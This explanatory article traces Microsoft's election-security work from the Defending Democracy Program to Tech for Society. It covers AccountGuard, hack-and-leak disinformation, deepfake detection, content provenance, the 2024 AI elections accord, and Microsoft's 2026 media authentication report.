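Neutze told the trade magazine Campaigns & Elections in March 2021 that "2020 overall was a success story in terms of having improved defenses," but added that campaigns should not rest on their laurels (*Microsoft Pitches Cybersecurity To U.S., European Campaigns As Hacking Fallout Continues*). This fairly careful claim is about defences, not defeated attackers, and the spread of training and better logins supports it. American intelligence agencies concluded that month that foreign adversaries had tried to interfere in the 2020 election, but found no indication that any had tried to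 alter the technical process of voting. That finding is reassuring about the vote, but it is little evidence of how secure campaigns' email was. The improvement in defences is also hard to credit to Microsoft in particular, since federal agencies, other companies and the election offices themselves had all been working on security since 2016.

His most persuasive argument concerns small organisations. In the other March interview, he said a candidate for parliament is likely to start with friends, volunteers, some relatives and perhaps one or two professionals. Such a team will not build its own security operation, so cheap tools with sensible settings probably help it more than they help a presidential campaign.

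### The Exchange hack

The March 2021 expansion came a week after Microsoft released fixes, on 2 March, for four flaws in Exchange Server, its software for organisations that run their own email. Hackers had been using the flaws to install back doors since as early as January. Campaigns & Elections cited an estimate of 250,000 vulnerable servers worldwide and noted that Microsoft was pitching protection to campaigns while it dealt with the consequences.

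Neutze replied that the recent attacks together proved that the attackers were determined and well resourced, and that people needed to pay more attention to security. He was right about the attackers, but his reply didn't answer the criticism. Skilled attackers are a reason to buy protection, but also to ask why the vendor's own product had four such flaws.

The flaws affected servers that customers ran themselves, whereas AccountGuard was for users of Microsoft's cloud service, so the hack didn't show that AccountGuard's protections had failed. But those protections would not have stopped it either. Hardware keys and login rules make stolen passwords less useful, and an attacker who breaks in through faulty software doesn't need to steal a password. The advice to campaigns was still good, because phishing remained a common way to break in, but it covered only the part of the risk that customers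 could control.

### Democracy Forward and Tech for Society

In the June 2021 feature, Microsoft still called Neutze head of the Defending Democracy Program. It had already announced a Democracy Forward Initiative, at first in connection with changes to its political donations, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft suspends PAC donations to members of Congress who voted against certification*. The new initiative took over the election work, though it is unclear exactly when. Badanes led it. CIPE's profile of her, *Finding Unique Avenues to Take Democracy Forward*, describes a wider remit that included support for local newspapers. By September 2026 she was general manager of a group called Tech for Society, which still works on elections.

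Two of the three services were still open in 2026. AccountGuard expanded to Nigeria, Kenya and South Africa in November 2024 (Microsoft, *Expanding AccountGuard to counter growing cyber threats in Africa*, 2024), and its website now lists 39 countries and the European Parliament. Members get hardware keys at a discount instead of free. Microsoft's *What is AccountGuard?*, on the same site, warns that the service does not make anyone "hack-proof" and that customers remain responsible for their own security. The campaign package costs $5.50 per user per month, and Microsoft still can't offer it in the same six states.

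Microsoft's main page for this work, *Tech for Society*, offers help to election offices but does not mention Election Security Advisors. ElectionGuard has moved partly outside Microsoft. The Council of State Governments, an association of American state officials, chose it as the first project of its Election Technology Initiative.

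## From disinformation to AI-generated media

As part of its fourth aim, countering disinformation, the Defending Democracy Program worked on forged recordings and on how people use emails stolen from campaigns. Login protections can stop someone from stealing emails, but they don't affect how people use the messages once they are out, and forging a recording doesn't require breaking into a mailbox. The work on forged recordings led the program to AI.

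### How a leak becomes disinformation

Leaked material tends to spread in stages, according to DW's *Cyber threat looms large over German elections* (2021). First, people who don't know its source share it on social media and in messaging apps. Once enough people have shared it, politicians with larger followings pick it up, and then journalists quote the politicians. The material is often genuine but distorted or taken out of context, so some experts call it "malinformation" instead of disinformation. For example, an attacker might publish an email in which a candidate says the party can't afford a pension rise, but leave out her next email, which says she has found the money.

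Most influence campaigns also make things up. *New steps to combat disinformation*, which Burt and Horvitz published in September 2020, cited Microsoft-supported research by Jacob Shapiro of Princeton. Shapiro counted 96 foreign influence campaigns against 30 countries between 2013 and 2019, and 93% of them included original content. People had to write, draw or film that content. A convincing recording of a candidate promising to cancel pensions would once have required a good impersonator or a skilled editor, but AI can now produce one cheaply. An attacker who finds nothing embarrassing in a stolen mailbox can invent something, using the emails to learn how the candidate talks and where she was on a given day.

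### What Neutze said about disinformation

Neutze spoke most clearly on the subject in the spring of 2021, when Germany was preparing for a federal election. He told DW that "hybrid attacks", which combine hacking with distorted information, "particularly worry us and others in the tech industry". Most of the phishing that Microsoft detected came from Russia and China, with some from North Korea and Iran. Neutze said groups from those countries were able to become active around the German vote and had, at least in part, a geopolitical interest in doing so. In March, hackers with suspected ties to Russia had sent infected links to several dozen members of the Bundestag and regional parliaments and broken into some of their accounts. The authorities thought the stolen data might appear online later in the year.

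That same month he told Campaigns & Elections that he was watching elections in the Netherlands, Finland, Estonia, the Czech Republic and especially Germany, where attackers could test tactics before using them in the American midterms. On disinformation, he wanted "to see if any interesting or novel techniques are being explored". He didn't say which techniques he had in mind, so it isn't clear that he meant deepfakes. In his March interview with Microsoft, he said the pandemic was moving campaigns online, which exposed them to more disinformation and hacking.

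In December 2025 the German government accused Russian military intelligence of a cyberattack on air traffic control and of spreading disinformation before the February 2025 general election, according to The Moscow Times' *Germany Blames Russia for Cyberattack on Air Safety, Election Interference* (2025). Russia called the charges absurd. The accusation fits Neutze's general point that the same governments use both cyberattacks and disinformation, but these two acts would not by themselves be the kind of hybrid attack he described, in which the disinformation uses material obtained by hacking.

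In an April 2020 post for Microsoft, Neutze urged everyone affected by cyber threats to join initiatives such as the Paris Call, a 2018 French declaration of principles for security online. Microsoft, the Canadian government and the Alliance for Securing Democracy led the work on the declaration's principle on elections. Their 2021 handbook, *Multi-Stakeholder insights*, treats disinformation during an election as a likely sign of a wider hybrid operation. A contributor from a European centre that studies hybrid threats recommends putting computer emergency staff, intelligence analysts and communications officers in one team before the vote. Brad Smith signed the introduction for Microsoft, and it is unclear what part Neutze played in the handbook.

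The second connection was the Carnegie partnership he advised. Thomas, Thompson and Wanless give its three aims as answering hard policy questions about influence operations, finding ways to understand their effects, and developing methods for measuring whether countermeasures work. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *Partnership for Countering Influence Operations*, the partnership consulted more than 1,000 people and organisations and ran surveys and reviews of existing research. It was sensible to fund work on effects, because finding out whether false posts changed anybody's mind is much harder than counting them.

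Searches in English and German found no statement by Neutze on AI or deepfakes, though he may have made one at an event that nobody transcribed. The DW article mentions deepfakes only in connection with Facebook. The titles of his five posts for Microsoft don't mention AI, and his posts of April and June 2020 are about securing accounts and elections. In the list of posts in Microsoft's *Defending Democracy Program*, those about disinformation and AI are credited to other people, including Smith and Eric Horvitz, the company's chief scientific officer. Neutze's link to AI is therefore through the programme he led, and Microsoft's opinions about deepfakes are not evidence of his own.

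### Scoring a face

That link is fairly direct in the September 2020 announcement. Burt and Horvitz presented the announcement as an important part of the Defending Democracy Program. They said the programme had helped Microsoft's researchers and engineers build one of the two technologies announced, a system for marking authentic files. The other, Video Authenticator, came from Microsoft Research and the company's advisers on responsible AI.

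Video Authenticator examined a photo or video and gave a percentage chance that someone had artificially manipulated it. For videos, it could give a new percentage for each frame during playback. Many deepfakes of the time put a generated face on a real person's head, which left a boundary where the two images met. The software looked for that boundary and for slight fading or grey tones that a viewer might miss. Microsoft built it using FaceForensics++, a public collection of manipulated faces, and tested it on another collection from the DeepFake Detection Challenge.

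Such a percentage is easy to misread. Suppose a newsroom checks 1,000 clips, ten of them fake, with a detector that detects 90% of fakes and wrongly flags 5% of genuine clips. It will flag nine fakes and about 50 genuine clips, so a flagged clip is still probably real. Burt and Horvitz gave no error rate for Video Authenticator, but they said that all AI detectors sometimes fail. They initially offered the tool only through the AI Foundation, a San Francisco organisation that was to help newsrooms and campaigns understand its limits.

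Burt and Horvitz also wrote that because deepfakes come from AI that can keep learning, it is "inevitable that they will beat conventional detection technology". Someone with access to a detector can run a fake through it, adjust the fake and try again until the score drops, and software can automate the process. The detector's developers often see a new kind of fake only after it is in circulation. A tool that looks for the edge of a pasted face can also miss a video that AI generates from scratch, which has no such edge. Burt and Horvitz therefore recommended detection for the short run, including the American election two months away, and a different approach for the longer term.

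### Marking a file at its source

Their longer-term answer was content provenance, a verifiable record attached to a file that shows who made it and how it was changed. This record helps honest publishers prove that their material is real, so nobody has to catch every fake.

The scheme relies on hashes and certificates. A hash is a short string of characters that software computes from a file's contents, and changing a single pixel produces a different string. A certificate is a digital credential that ties the file to its publisher. Suppose the BBC publishes an interview with a minister. A tool in Azure computes the hashes and attaches them to the video together with the BBC's certificate. When a viewer opens the video, software such as a browser extension computes the hashes again and compares them. If someone has cut half a sentence from the minister's answer, the hashes no longer match.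 The forger can compute new hashes for the edited version but can't sign them as the BBC without the broadcaster's secret key.

The BBC, CBC/Radio-Canada and the New York Times agreed to test the technology in a consortium called Project Origin. In 2021 Microsoft, Adobe, the BBC and other companies founded the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, or C2PA, to write a common technical standard.

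Even when provenance technology works perfectly, it shows only where a file came from and whether anyone has altered it since. A publisher can still sign a false report. A missing record is weak evidence that a file is fake as long as most genuine photos and videos don't have one. Burt and Horvitz acknowledged that the technology would have to be widely adopted to have much effect, and they paired it with public education, including an online quiz on spotting deepfakes and radio advertisements encouraging Americans to pause before sharing news.

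Neither tool does much about hack-and-leak operations, the danger Neutze stressed in his posts. Stolen emails are usually real, so there is no manipulation to detect, and a campaign would be unlikely to want to certify them. The 2020 technologies addressed manipulated media, a related problem, so campaigns still needed the security keys.

### The 2024 accord

Before the New Hampshire primary in January 2024, voters got phone calls in which an AI-made copy of Joe Biden's voice told them not to vote. Smith used the calls as his example in GZERO Media's *Voters beware*, recorded at the Munich Security Conference that February. Video Authenticator could not have helped, because it analysed images, not audio. Provenance certificates would not have helped much either, because people don't expect them with phone calls.

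At the same conference, technology companies including Microsoft announced an accord against deceptive AI content in that year's elections. As EU Cyber Direct's *Safeguarding democracy* explains, the companies agreed to make their own tools harder to misuse. This involves assessing risks, having testers try to produce forbidden material, and running software that screens requests before the AI answers them. The companies also promised to do more work on provenance and watermarks, and to look for and respond to deceptive content. In GZERO Media's *Tech accord on AI & elections will help manage the 'new reality'*, Smith said the accord would help to manage the problem but would not completely solve it. Its main gap is that forgers can still use software from developers who did not sign it.

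Microsoft then trained political staff and candidates in Brussels and across the European Union's 27 member states on the risks of deepfakes, according to its *Addressing the deepfake challenge ahead of the European elections* (2024). By this time Democracy Forward had taken over from Neutze's programme. One of its workshops involved Madeleine Daepp, a Microsoft researcher, who describes it in an episode of Microsoft Research's podcast *Ideas* about her work with Robert Osazuwa Ness on generative AI in Taiwan and India.

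### Did deepfakes affect the 2024 elections?

Microsoft's own executives thought the effect was small. Smith told Reuters that the company had not seen significant use of AI for disinformation in the European Parliament elections (iTnews, *Few AI deepfakes identified in EU elections, Microsoft president says*). In November, a week after the American election, GZERO Media (2024) reported that Teresa Hutson, a Microsoft vice president, said deepfakes had not significantly altered election results. She was more worried that people had become less confident about what they saw online.

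These statements deserve some weight, because Microsoft tracks foreign influence campaigns and had spent the year warning about deepfakes, so admitting that few had appeared did not help its case for new tools. But Microsoft also sells generative AI, which gives it a reason to report that the technology did little harm. Neither statement is a measurement. Measuring the effect of the New Hampshire calls would require knowing who answered them, who believed them, and how many of those people would otherwise have voted. A fake can also keep some people from voting without changing who wins, so "no significant effect on the result" does not rule out harm.

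Hutson called the loss of trust the "liar's dividend". The term usually refers more narrowly to the advantage a dishonest person gains when the public knows that fakes exist, because they can dismiss a genuine recording as AI. A politician caught on tape can benefit even if nobody has made a deepfake of them. Detection is a poor remedy because a low score only indicates that a recording is probably genuine. Provenance is better suited, but only when the person who made the recording used a device or program that signs its files, which is rare for secret recordings.

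### Microsoft's 2026 report on authentication

By 2026 Microsoft had become more cautious about provenance too. Its report *Media Integrity and Authentication* concludes that no single method can prevent digital deception, according to Biometric Update's *Media authentication an emerging front in battle against deepfakes*, which covered it that February. The report compares three methods:

| Method | How it works | Main weakness |
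|---|---|---|
| Provenance record (C2PA) | Attaches signed information about a file's origin and edits | Websites can strip it when someone uploads the file |
| Invisible watermark | Alters the image or sound slightly, in a pattern that software can read | A determined attacker may remove or imitate it |
| Fingerprint ("soft hash") | Gives similar files similar codes, so that a compressed copy still matches the original | Needs a database of originals and can produce false matches |

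Used together, these methods can partly make up for one another's weaknesses. If a social network strips the provenance record from a photo, a watermark in the image can still point to a stored copy of it. Jessica Young, who co-chaired the study and works in the chief scientific officer's department at Microsoft, told Biometric Update that it isn't possible to prevent every attack or to stop some platforms from removing the records. She favours showing people the most reliable signals and using the other methods as support, including for investigators who examine a file by hand.

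The more troubling problem is that attackers can use authentication to mislead people. Digital Watch's *Microsoft outlines challenges in verifying AI-generated media* describes attacks in which a subtle edit makes real content seem fake, or fake content seem real. For instance, someone could use an AI tool to change a patch of sky in a genuine photo of a protest. If the tool records that AI edited the picture, and a website reduces this record to a label reading "AI", viewers will probably assume that the protest never happened. Someone could also display a fake image on a good screen and photograph it with a camera that signs its pictures, which would give the fake a valid signature.

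In 2020, Burt and Horvitz said that their reader would tell people "with a high degree of accuracy" that content was authentic. That is still true in the narrow sense that the hashes match, but the 2026 report is more realistic about what viewers conclude from a match or a label. Microsoft is also still working on detection. In January 2026, it took part in the British government's Deepfake Detection Challenge, where more than 350 experts worked on spotting synthetic media.

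Young also said that text presents an entirely different set of difficulties. Even a perfect provenance record would not catch a chatbot's wrong answer about where to vote, because the answer does come from the company named in the record. NPR reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (November 2026) that chatbots, including Microsoft's Copilot, had given wrong information about voting.
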